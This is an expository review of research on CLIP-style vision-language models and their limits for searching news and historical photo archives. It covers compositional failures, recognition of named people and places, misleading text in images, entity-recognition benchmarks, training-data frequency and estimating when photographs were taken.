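CLIP sometimes fails on details that are plainly visible in an image. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, a model must choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another part swaps adjectives, so that a black jacket and a blue sky become a blue jacket and a black sky. CLIP scored 62 per cent on adjectives, 61 per cent on relations expressed by verbs and 56 per cent on spatial relations, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

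Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran the usual retrieval tests on COCO and Flickr30K with the words in the captions shuffled. Most models lost little accuracy, and shuffling parts of the images had a similarly small effect. Knowing which things appear is usually enough to find the right image in these datasets, and the contrastive loss rewards the same kind of matching. They therefore argue that training does little to make models learn how the things are arranged. They then fine-tuned CLIP with similar images and reordered captions in each batch. The resulting model, now known as NegCLIP, did much better on these tests.

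Critics object that many of the wrong captions are odd sentences. A language model that had never seen the picture might reject the one about grass eating a horse, so a high score needn't show that a model understands the image. This objection casts more doubt on high ARO scores than on low ones, because CLIP scored poorly even though many of the wrong captions were easy to spot. Later benchmarks such as SugarCrepe use wrong captions that are fluent and make sense.

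A more serious objection is that a low score may not mean the information is missing from the embeddings. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed the failure on computer-generated scenes with two objects. Asked whether a picture showed, say, an orange square and a blue triangle or the reverse, CLIP was right 50 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to report the colour of a given object. On one dataset of plain shapes, it was right 96 per cent of the time from the image embedding and 100 per cent from the text embedding, compared with 12 per cent for guessing.

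Both embeddings therefore contained the right pairing of colours and objects, but the similarity score barely reflected it. The evidence for this pairing is stronger for images than for text. With encoders trained to detect colours without linking them to objects, the same kind of classifier still reached 66 per cent from images and 85 per cent from text. CLIP's image result is well above that level, but its text result is less decisive.

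Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single linear transformation of the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as negatives. This made the scores better at distinguishing correct pairings of attributes and objects from incorrect ones. The image embeddings don't change, so an archive could apply the transformation without reprocessing its images.

Word-order tests are only partly relevant to identifying events. A model that ignored word order could still separate "climate march, Glasgow" from "climate march, London", because the two queries contain different words. Order matters for a query such as "Glasgow protest against a decision made in London", for which the same model may return pictures from either city.

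### How much one vector can hold

Uesaka and colleagues prove that vectors with a fixed number of entries cannot reproduce every possible set of ideal scores. The scores for $N$ images and $N$ texts form an $N \times N$ table. If each embedding has $d$ numbers, the table has rank at most $d$, so every row is a weighted sum of at most $d$ basic rows. The free constant raises the limit to $d+1$. For ViT-L/14, where $d$ is 768, the limit is 769. If the ideal table for 10,000 distinct events has a higher rank, no choice of embeddings can match it exactly.

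The limit applies to the exact scores, but a search only needs the scores to be in the right order. Even in two dimensions, 10,000 events could be spaced evenly around a circle, with each event's text at the same angle as its pictures. Every picture would then score highest with its own text, although its cosine similarity to the next closest text would be only about 0.0000002 lower. With hundreds of dimensions, the gaps could be much larger.

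Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that two separate encoders joined by a single score can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as desired. This is compatible with the rank limit, because an exact fit may need longer embeddings than a particular model has. Their proof also ignores the effects of limited data and imperfect training, so it does not show what CLIP has learned.

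In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) measured what information from a caption CLIP's text vectors keep. They trained a language model to reconstruct a caption from its vector alone, then tested it on invented prompts such as "a crab lifting a rhino". The table shows the share of prompts it reconstructed word for word.

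| Text encoder | Numbers in the vector | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 13.2% |
| NegCLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 28.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 28.5% |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on text alone | 768 | 41.6% |
| Encoder trained to preserve the caption | 1,024 | 92.9% |

NegCLIP's vectors are the same length as the smaller CLIP model's, but more than twice as many captions were recovered exactly from them. For captions this simple, vector length is not the main obstacle, and training matters a great deal. The encoder in the last row had longer vectors, but its result shows that a single vector can hold nearly everything in such a caption.

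Exact recovery is a strict standard, since turning "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp" counts as a failure. Rebuilding a sentence is also much harder than reporting one colour out of eight, which helps to reconcile these results with the perfect text classifier described earlier. The prompts combined people and animals with actions and positions, but none tested place names or dates. The experiment covered only text, so it doesn't show how much an image vector keeps about the background of a crowd scene.

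Uesaka and colleagues propose representing each picture or text as a set of weighted vectors and comparing these sets with a more flexible formula. When trained on three million image-text pairs, this method raised average accuracy on 13 classification benchmarks from 67.0 to 69.0 per cent when a simple classifier used the embeddings. They did not test whether it finds particular events more often.

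### Half-truths

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) shows that when an editor adds a visibly wrong detail to a query, the picture's CLIP score usually rises, although it should fall. Each test starts with a short, correct description of a picture, such as "a log". The researchers then turn it into what they call a half-truth by adding one plausible but false detail. The detail is either a second item ("a log and zebras") or a relation, such as elephants being away from the log when they are near it. Language models drafted the false details, and the researchers checked the final examples against the pictures by hand.

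On COCO images, CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score in 34.0 per cent of cases overall and 27.8 per cent of cases involving relations, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. NegCLIP did better overall but still scored below 50 per cent on relations.

| Model | All cases | Added item | Added relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
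| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

CLIP can often detect when a caption names the wrong object. In a test by Hessel and colleagues, the false caption replaced one noun with a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2 per cent of the time. Such a swap removes a word that matched the picture, whereas an added detail leaves the matching words in place and may make the text look more like a typical web caption. Kargi and colleagues blame training on whole captions, which never teaches a model to check each part against the picture.

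The ideal score would handle these cases correctly, because the probability of zebras given a picture without any is close to zero. CLIP fails on them because the trained model falls short of the ideal. By contrast, even the ideal score would tie two marches if a blurred crowd scene could show either one.

CS-CLIP (Component-Supervised CLIP), the remedy that Kargi and colleagues propose, is a fine-tuned CLIP. A language model splits each training caption into short phrases that describe either one item or a relation between two. It also writes a false version of each phrase, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". Fine-tuning then adds this loss, along with a matching one that picks the right image for each phrase:

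$$L_{\text{phrase}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,u)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x,u_j)/\tau}+e^{s(x,\tilde u)/\tau}}$$

Here $u$ is the true phrase, $\tilde u$ is its false version, and the $u_j$ are the true phrases from all the images in the batch, including $u$. Each batch holds only 128 pairs, but the false phrase gives every pair a hard negative. Search works as before.

CS-CLIP gave the correct short text the higher score in 76.4 per cent of the COCO cases. Most of the gain came from using the false phrases in training, as otherwise similar training without them reached only 47.7 per cent. When a different language model wrote the false details in the test, CS-CLIP's result fell to 67.2 per cent, still far above CLIP's 28.6 per cent.

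A model could also pass by always scoring shorter texts higher, so the researchers also tested texts with a correct detail added. CS-CLIP ranked the correct longer text first, the short text second and the half-truth last in 58.2 per cent of COCO cases, more often than the models they compared it with. However, it lost some general ability, with average zero-shot classification accuracy falling from 63.6 to 59.9 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO also lowered it, to 62.0 per cent.

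These experiments test objects, attributes and relations, and none of them tests specific events. The false details were ones that a person could disprove by looking at the picture. "A street protest in Glasgow" is a similar half-truth for a London photograph only if something in the picture identifies London. With a blurred crowd, a model trained to reject "Glasgow" could succeed only by memorising the photograph or picking up some accidental clue. (Whether fine-tuning on news teaches anything more general is a question for a later section.)

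### General and specific labels

A more specific label gets a higher ideal score if the picture supports it. Suppose one caption in 100 mentions a dog and one in 5,000 mentions a poodle. For a clear photograph of a poodle, "dog" scores $\ln 100$, or 4.6, and "poodle" scores $\ln 5{,}000$, or 8.5. If the dog is too blurred for anyone to identify its breed, the two labels get the same score.

CLIP departs from this pattern when the specific part of a text is a detail added to a general label. In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) compared how wrong labels and wrong details affect CLIP's scores. On six classification datasets, replacing the right label with a wrong one, such as "car" for a bird, lowered the score by 5.91 on average. Keeping the right label but adding a wrong detail, such as blue wheels for a bird, lowered it by only 0.23. On the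 flower dataset, texts with mismatched details scored slightly higher than those with matching ones.

These figures are cosines multiplied by 100, so they can be read as logarithms of ratios. A wrong label makes the pairing about 370 times less likely, while a wrong detail makes it only about 1.3 times less likely. A language model wrote the details for whole classes, so some correct details may not have been visible in a given picture, which would narrow the gap. But a bird with wheels should still score far below an ordinary bird.

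Xue and colleagues improved classification by comparing the descriptions with random crops of each picture, so that a small feature fills more of the frame. A search index could store embeddings of crops for the same reason, but each crop would make the index larger.

In "climate march in Glasgow", the word "march" may act like a label and "Glasgow" like a weak detail. If so, most of the score would come from the scene type, even when the city is recognisable in the picture. Xue and colleagues didn't test place names, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

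### Abstract queries in historical photo collections

Archives also receive queries for ideas that no single object represents. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which R@1 fell fivefold when queries changed from captions to concepts. "People chopping vegetables" describes what a picture shows, whereas "working class life" is an interpretation of it. People probably seldom caption a photograph of a factory canteen "working class life", even when the phrase fits, so the two rarely occur together in training data.

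Sebastian and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in three historical collections: German colonial photographs, the work of the Catalan press photographer Josep Maria Sagarra, and post-war Dutch press pictures. They used subject terms from the Art and Architecture Thesaurus, a standard vocabulary that arranges terms from broad to narrow. For each term, they measured how similar its pictures' embeddings were to one another and how close the term's text embedding was to the average of those embeddings.

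Broad terms were no harder to search for overall. The correlation between a term's depth in the hierarchy and the quality of its search results was almost zero across the collections (0.003), although it was positive for the Sagarra pictures alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fivefold drop, because Rodriguez and colleagues compared concepts with full captions, whereas this study compared catalogue terms with one another. A term's level in a thesaurus is also only a rough guide to how abstract it is.

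The two measurements were also almost unrelated (a correlation of $-0.03$), so a search can fail in different ways. The image encoder placed pictures of featherwork close together, but the word "featherwork" lay far from them. The word "exhibitions" lay close to the average of its pictures, but the pictures varied too much to form a tight group. For "elections", the pictures were scattered and the word was far from their average.

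Fine-tuning on the collections raised average search quality from 0.114 to 0.259 on NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to correct pictures near the top of the results. The fine-tuning mostly moved words closer to their pictures and did little to bring scattered pictures together. Photographs of a single march could be just as scattered, since a speaker on a stage and police in a side street may look very different.

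## Does CLIP recognise named places, people and organisations?

CLIP recognises many famous people and places but does much worse with obscure ones. A name in a query can raise the score of a picture that shows the thing itself, such as a landmark or a well-known face. It can also raise the score of a picture that shows the name written on a banner, or a flag, building style or type of vegetation that suggests a part of the world.

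*Focus! Relevant and Sufficient Context Selection for News Image Captioning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2022) sorts the names, dates and times in news captions by whether a picture can show them. It counts people and organisations ("who") and buildings, cities and countries ("where") as visually grounded, but not dates and times ("when") or a miscellaneous group that includes the names of wars and sports events. In two collections of *New York Times* captions, more than 93 per cent mention a "who" and more than half mention a "where".

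Zhou and colleagues used this division to help a program write captions. A fine-tuned CLIP picks the two sentences of the news article that best match the photograph, and the program takes the people and places from them. A second tool searches the rest of the article for dates linked to those names. On one of the collections, the program reproduced 25.9 per cent of the names in the published captions, up from 22.2 per cent.

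The division describes what a picture could show in principle. A person can identify a little-known mayor from a portrait only if they have seen her before, and a CLIP-style model can do so only if its training data included pictures of her.

### People

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, searched CLIP's image encoders for neurons that respond to particular people. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number for each picture or part of a picture, and the researchers looked at which pictures produced the highest numbers. One neuron responded to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings and also to the written word "spider". Another responded to Donald Trump, the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

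"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to Donald Trump. To test it, the researchers labelled about 650 pictures by hand, covering the neuron's whole range of outputs. Among pictures with outputs more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. Pictures of associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon produced weaker responses. Because of such associations, a search for one politician may return pictures of another who often appears in the same stories. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a single dedicated one.

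Radford and colleagues tested how often CLIP's similarity score picks the right name for a photograph of a celebrity. It picked correctly 59.2 per cent of the time from a list of 100 names and 43.3 per cent of the time from a list of 1,000.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested less common faces in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* to see whether someone could use a CLIP-style model to find out if a person's photographs were in its training data. They gave the model up to 30 photographs of each actor and 1,000 possible names, and repeated the test with 21 wordings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. The model's answer for each wording was the name it matched to the most photographs. They counted an actor as recognised if at least one of the 21 answers was right.

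This test was applied to models trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION. The models recognised at least 69 per cent of the 144 actors who appeared fewer than 300 times each in the training data, and none of the eight who did not appear at all. Even among actors with only 25 to 50 pictures in the data, the largest model recognised about three in five.

In a second experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues controlled the number of pictures directly by adding captioned photographs of 100 actors to a set of 2.8 million pairs and training new models on it. A model trained with one picture per actor recognised 24.9 per cent of them. This rose to about two-thirds with ten pictures and more than 95 per cent with 75. Ten pictures make up a share of this set about 40 times as large as the share that 25 to 50 pictures make up of LAION, yet the recognition rates are similar. The number of examples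 may therefore matter more than their share of the data, although the LAION model was also larger.

An archive search would be less accurate than these rates suggest, because it has to judge each photograph separately, usually with one wording, and because faces in a crowd are much smaller than those in portraits of actors. The LAION test produced no false matches, but this is weak evidence because it included only eight absent actors. The controlled experiment provides stronger evidence, with a false-match rate below 1.8 per cent among 100 absent actors.

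### Places and regional cues

Goh and colleagues also found neurons for regions of the world, ranging in size from the northern hemisphere to the US West Coast. They estimate that these make up about 4 per cent of the neurons in the layer they studied. A region neuron can respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife, local script, public figures and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Some also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map.

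The cues differ greatly in reliability. The researchers labelled more than 400 pictures for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", without seeing the neuron's outputs. Flags and country names produced the strongest responses, but medium responses were far more common and came mostly from people's apparent ethnicity. A model that relies on apparent ethnicity could easily place a photograph of Black Londoners in Africa.

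A flag is better evidence of a country, but it doesn't identify the event. Scottish flags appear at football matches, independence rallies and climate marches. Demonstrators also carry the flags of other countries, so a crowd with a Ukrainian flag may be in Kyiv or at a solidarity march in Berlin. Architecture and vegetation usually only narrow down the location. For example, sandstone tenements might suggest Glasgow, but Edinburgh has them too.

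CLIP can sometimes recognise places more precisely. In its post *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognised San Francisco in staff members' own photographs, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The researchers could not find a "San Francisco" neuron, so CLIP can recognise a place even when no neuron for it has been found. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns a heavily photographed city, and the post gives no error count.

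Radford and colleagues provide a measurement. They gave each test photograph the coordinates of the most similar picture in a set of a million with known locations. About a third of these guesses fell within 25 kilometres of the right place, and 79 per cent within 2,500 kilometres. This method compares pictures with pictures and never uses a place name. It shows that CLIP's image embeddings contain information about location, but a text query for "Glasgow" also depends on the text encoder having linked the name to the right features. (A later section covers the locations of news photographs.)

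### Words in the picture

CLIP can read some of the text in a picture, which lets it match the names of people, places and organisations it has never learned to recognise by appearance. A legible "Glasgow" on a banner raises the image's score for a query containing that word. GDELT's search of Russian television worked partly this way, returning frames with "China" or Tucker Carlson's name on screen.

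Text in a picture can also override what the picture shows. Goh and colleagues wrote the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave the label "iPod" 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. To measure the effect, they wrote words over 1,000 photographs in the same way and counted how often the top label changed to the one they were aiming for. Without added text, CLIP labelled 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly.

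| Text added | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues looked for words that worked well, so these rates are not typical. A wrong top label also doesn't prove that CLIP failed to recognise the animal, because each label named only one thing and there was no label such as "a meerkat with the word iPod written on it". Even if CLIP did recognise the animal, a search for "iPod" would still return the meerkat.

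News photographs often contain text that could mislead CLIP in the same way. A placard in London may say "Glasgow" because the summit is in Glasgow, and a broadcaster's caption may name a city where the reporter isn't. The problem is especially acute for organisations because a picture usually shows them only through logos, uniforms and signs. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to brands, but a company whose logo appears at a march could be the organiser, a sponsor or the target of the protest.

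Text also has to be large enough to read. A banner a twentieth of a photograph's width is only about 11 pixels wide once the image is shrunk to 224 pixels, narrower than one of ViT-L/14's 14-pixel squares. The writing system matters too. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that CLIP could recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script and link it to the right region, but found no case where it understood a word in a non-Latin script. CLIP might therefore link an Arabic banner naming a city only to the Middle East. Newer models with multilingual training data may do better.

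### Six million Wikipedia entries

The tests described so far give the model a short list of names to choose from. Hu, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition*, built a much harder test called OVEN, in which the model must choose from 6,063,945 English Wikipedia entries. Each case pairs a picture with a question that sets the level of detail, such as "What is the model of the car?" The pictures come from 14 existing datasets and show things like landmarks, animals, plants, cars and aircraft.

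The simplest way to use CLIP here is to compare the picture with every entry's name and ignore the question. In the part of the test built from image-recognition datasets, this method was right about 5 per cent of the time. That is far better than guessing among six million entries, but too low for reliable identification. On a smaller set that annotators had checked, CLIP scored 5.2 per cent and PaLI-17B, a Google model that writes out its answer, scored 31.6 per cent. People with search engines scored 77.7 per cent on 100 of these cases, taking more than four minutes for each.

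Hu and colleagues also tried CLIP2CLIP, which compares the picture and the question with each entry's name and Wikipedia picture. As the number of possible answers grew from 20,000 to six million, its accuracy fell sharply at first and then more slowly.

Fine-tuning can teach CLIP new names without improving its recognition of other entities. CLIP Fusion, which adds new layers to CLIP, was trained on about five million examples of 7,943 entities. It recognised a third of its test pictures of those entities, but did no better than plain CLIP on others. WikiCLIP (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did much better on new entities. It leaves the image encoder unchanged and builds an embedding for each Wikipedia entry from its picture and description. Its hard negatives in training combine an entry's picture with the description of a similar-looking entity, so the model has to use the text as well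 as the picture.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on the part of OVEN drawn from image-recognition datasets. "Trained" entities appeared in the OVEN training set and "new" ones did not.

| Model | Trained entities | New entities |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| CLIP2CLIP | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| CLIP Fusion | 33.6 | 4.8 |
| WikiCLIP, large | 35.5 | 28.5 |
| AutoVER 13B, which writes its answer | 63.6 | 24.5 |
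| GPT-4V, not fine-tuned | 29.8 | 19.3 |
| GPT5-nano, not fine-tuned | 23.7 | 13.0 |

WikiCLIP used a list of two million entries instead of six million, which makes its task easier but probably accounts for little of the gap. It also used a much larger image encoder than the CLIP models in the table. In a separate test, replacing that encoder with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reduced WikiCLIP's accuracy from 61.2 to 41.6 per cent. WikiCLIP takes about 14 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for AutoVER, because it can compute the embeddings of all entries in advance.

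GPT-4V and GPT5-nano, both multimodal language models from OpenAI, did much better than plain CLIP without OVEN training. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and GPT5-nano is a small, cheap model, so their results don't show what the best multimodal language models could do by the end of 2026.

OVEN also differs from news photography. *M³-VQA* (2026) points out that OVEN lacks pictures with several entities, and introduces a new dataset to address this. A news picture may show a minister, a landmark and a company logo at once, and a single image embedding has to represent them all.

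### A particular object among 100 million pictures

Even when a text query describes an object in detail, CLIP-style models often fail to find it in a large collection. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tests this with 1,000 particular objects, including artworks, buildings and products. The researchers mixed 4,715 photographs of these objects into about 100 million Flickr pictures collected in 2014. All the objects became public later, so none of the Flickr pictures can show them. For the text queries, GPT-4o drafted long descriptions of each object's appearance, and the researchers corrected them.

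The results are mean average precision, and a photograph ranked below the top 1,000 counts as not found.

| Model | Training pairs | Text to image | Image to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, 224 pixels | 400 million | 0.046 | 0.070 |
| CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 400 million | 0.058 | 0.094 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L, 224 pixels | 2 billion | 0.070 | 0.094 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L, 224 pixels | 2.5 billion | 0.092 | 0.117 |
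| SigLIP ViT-L, 384 pixels | 10 billion | 0.181 | 0.196 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L, 512 pixels | 10 billion | 0.198 | 0.208 |

The best result is more than three times CLIP's but still low. Models did worst when the object was small or the background cluttered, as a landmark behind a crowd would often be. The best models performed similarly with text and image queries, so a good description can work nearly as well as a photograph. In one test, averaging the text and image scores improved on the image query alone by 0.061.

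ILIAS doesn't test names. An editor who types "the Duke of Wellington statue" relies on the model having linked that name to the statue's appearance. For an obscure object, a description ("a bronze rider with a traffic cone on his head") is likely to work better than a name.

### How often a name appears in the training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on the number of training pairs that contain it. They took 4,029 concepts from existing tests and counted the pairs in which the word appeared in the caption and tagging software also found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP-style models trained on four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $f$:

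$$A(f)\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$. Suppose a model recognises 30 per cent of the pictures of a building that has 100 training examples, and that $b$ is 10. It would need 1,000 examples to reach 40 per cent and 100,000 to reach 60. (These figures are invented, and the line has to flatten before 100 per cent.)

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because those concepts have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell, but the models still did better on common concepts. So did models trained entirely on machine-made pictures and captions.

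Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. Telling a wormsnake from other snakes is harder than recognising a dog, whatever the number of examples, so comparing different concepts can't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. The controlled experiment with actors helps because Hintersdorf and colleagues varied only the number of pictures. The recognition rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, at least for faces.

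Most names are rare in training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the concepts they counted were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. They collected pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts and tested 40 CLIP-style models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 categories, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

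CLIP is less likely to recognise a little-known town square than the frequency of the town's name in captions suggests. "Glasgow" appears in many captions, but few of those pictures show any particular street. This is especially a problem because the ideal score rewards a correct rare name more than a common one, so the names that would separate pictures best are the ones CLIP is least likely to have learned.

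Besides adding training data, a system can look up a reference picture of the entity when it searches, as CLIP2CLIP and WikiCLIP do. Hu and colleagues found that CLIP2CLIP matched or beat PaLI on entries with fewer than 2,500 Wikipedia views a month, although PaLI was clearly better on popular ones. In another test, WikiCLIP scored 56 per cent on new entities after training on about 700 entities, compared with 58 per cent after training on all 7,943. An archive could use this method for a town square by storing a few labelled photographs of it, without retraining the model.

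### How names drop out of the captions

Some training sets contain few names because their makers removed them. In Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million image-caption pairs, general nouns replace names, so a film star becomes "actor". A model trained only on these captions can learn what actors at a premiere look like but has almost no way to learn their names. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore had to add captions with names for their controlled experiment.

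Captions written by AI models can have a similar effect. A model describes what is visible in the image, and can add a name only if it recognises the subject or the name appears in text it can read. The machine-written captions for TIPSv2's panda image left out "china", which the original alt-text included. For the Glasgow march, a machine-written caption would probably mention rain and cardboard signs but not the city. TIPSv2's weak result on VisualNews fits this explanation, but the models in that comparison also differ in other ways. Mixing machine-written captions with the original alt-text, as TIPSv2 does, keeps at least some of the names.

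Selecting only English captions also removes names. A local newspaper will probably caption a picture of a square in Izmir in Turkish, so the filter discards the pair. Pouget and colleagues (2024) found in *No Filter* that English-only filtering made CLIP-style models worse at recognising culturally diverse content, including landmarks outside the West. Standard tests such as ImageNet and COCO didn't reveal the loss, because models trained on the filtered data scored higher on them. Training first on pairs in all languages and then on English ones recovered much of this knowledge without lowering the standard scores.

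SigLIP 2 and Meta CLIP 2 were trained on captions in many languages, and their papers report better results on tests of where a picture comes from. Better geographic knowledge doesn't necessarily help a model find a particular object. On ILIAS, the ViT-B version of SigLIP 2 scored 0.104 with text queries, slightly below the 0.111 of the original SigLIP at the same size and resolution.

Meta CLIP 2 limits the number of image-text pairs for common concepts, which should help it learn names that have some captioned pictures. But this can't add pictures of a street that nobody has photographed and named online.

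## Can CLIP tell when a picture was taken?

CLIP can often estimate the age of a car or phone, and it can sort photographs into broad periods. It cannot reliably identify the year a photograph was taken, and it usually cannot identify the exact day.

Dating an object in a photograph is different from identifying the decade the photograph was taken or the exact day of the event it shows. Suppose someone photographs a 1965 car at a rally in May 2015. A program that answers "1965" has dated the car correctly but is 50 years off for the photograph.

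A photograph can't be older than the newest object in it. If a marcher is holding a phone that went on sale in September 2021, the picture can't show the London march of 2019. An older phone doesn't rule out either march, since people keep phones for years.

### One prompt per year

To probe a model for dates, researchers write one sentence for each year, such as "Was built in the year 1965", and embed them all with the text encoder. The predicted year is the one whose embedding $t_y$ has the highest dot product with the picture's embedding $x$:

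$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\; x\cdot t_y$$

*A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) applied this method to 37 CLIP-style models, using 325 sentences covering the years 1700 to 2024. Its test set, TIME10k, has 10,091 pictures of manufactured objects from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons. The correct answer for each picture is the year the object first appeared, regardless of when the photograph was taken.

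The best model, a version of EVA-CLIP, was off by 6.2 years on average. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was off by 7.0 years and its smaller ViT-B/32 by 9.5. These averages depend heavily on the mix of objects, as the results for the best model show:

| Objects | Pictures | Years covered | Average error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4,393 | 1888–2024 | 2.6 |
| Mobile phones | 4,337 | 1984–2024 | 2.7 |
| Ships | 841 | 1744–1999 | 18.1 |
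| Musical instruments | 436 | 1715–2009 | 32.9 |
| Aircraft | 69 | 1893–2017 | 14.3 |
| Weapons and ammunition | 15 | 1939–2003 | 33.5 |

Cars and phones make up more than 86 per cent of the pictures. If all six groups counted equally, the average error would be about 17 years. For the weapons, always answering 1971 would never be wrong by more than 32 years, so the model did worse than a fixed guess, although 15 pictures are too few to prove much. Cars and phones change visibly every few years, and websites often give their model year, whereas a violin from 1800 looks much like one from 1900.

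The wording of the sentence matters as much as the choice of model. With the year alone ("1965"), CLIP's average error was 48.3 years. "Year 1965" reduced it to 19.9 years and "Was built in the year 1965" to 8.8. The paper also gives 9.5 for ViT-B/32 with this last wording and doesn't explain the difference. "First appeared in the year 1965" describes the labels exactly but gave an error of 15.2 years, perhaps because web captions seldom use that wording.

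A minority of very inaccurate guesses must account for most of the 48-year error. Tekaya and colleagues also used a score from 0 to 1 that gives full credit for small errors and none for errors of more than 15 to 50 years, depending on the object's age. The bare year still scored 0.70, so at least 70 per cent of its guesses received some credit.

Some models failed altogether. An OpenCLIP model trained on CommonPool, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, was off by 144.5 years, a small model called ViTamin-S by 75.8, and a DFN model by 34.4. Tekaya and colleagues suggest that poor training data may be to blame, but a larger ViTamin model trained on the same data as ViTamin-S was off by only 6.5 years. All 37 models were tested with the same sentence, so some might date pictures more accurately with different wording.

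Buildings are harder to date than cars. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of pictures of 55,546 buildings with construction years from 1001 to 2024. CLIP's estimates of the construction year were off by 78 years on average and came within five years for 12.8 per cent of the test pictures. YearCLIP, a version with trained layers, reduced the average error to 39.5 years.

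Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal language model, estimated the year of construction to within five years for 24 per cent of the least-viewed buildings on Wikipedia and 58 per cent of the most-viewed. Szu-Tu and colleagues conclude that such models rely on memorised facts about famous buildings. CLIP did slightly worse on the most-viewed buildings than on the least-viewed. Even if a model dates a Victorian town hall correctly, a photograph of a march in front of it could have been taken at any time since the hall was built.

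### Years along a curve

The 325 year sentences form a curve in CLIP's embedding space, roughly in chronological order. Tekaya and colleagues found this curve using kernel PCA, which finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most. When they reduced the embeddings to a single dimension, the resulting order of the years had a correlation of 0.96 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect. The curve bends, so one dimension doesn't capture all of it. Dating improved as they added dimensions, up to about 13 of ViT-B/32's 512, and then levelled off.

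They then fitted a smooth line through the year embeddings and dated each picture by the nearest point on it. This reduced ViT-B/32's error from 9.5 to 8.8 years but didn't help EVA-CLIP. The fitted line puts the years in almost perfect order, but that is weak evidence about CLIP because the researchers sorted the years before fitting it. The 0.96 is better evidence because kernel PCA didn't use the order. Some of that order may come from spelling, since years in the same decade share three digits.

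Because the curve is smooth, nearby years presumably have similar embeddings, so changing "2019" to "2021" in a search query may hardly change the ranking.

### Dating the photograph itself

In *Blind Dates*, Barancová, Wevers and van Noord (2023) tested OpenCLIP on 39,866 dated photographs from the Dutch press agency De Boer, taken between 1950 and 1999 and mostly black and white. They used the prompt "a photograph from the year" followed by each year in turn, and the average error was 15.8 years. If the pictures were spread evenly over the 50 years, random guesses would be off by about 17 years on average, and answering 1975 every time would be off by only 12.5.

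The model's estimates tended to be too early, apparently because it associates black-and-white pictures with the distant past. Colouring the photographs with software reduced the error to 13.2 years and shifted the estimates towards later dates.

A simple classifier trained on the image embeddings did much better, with an error of 6.65 years on the original pictures and 6.79 on the coloured ones. The embeddings therefore contained a good deal of date information that the year prompts did not extract. Similarly, CLIP's embeddings can contain the right pairing of colours and objects even when the similarity score barely reflects it. The classifier was more accurate on pictures showing people, cars or buses, and less accurate on those showing boats, trains or horses. People probably help because clothes and hairstyles change over time.

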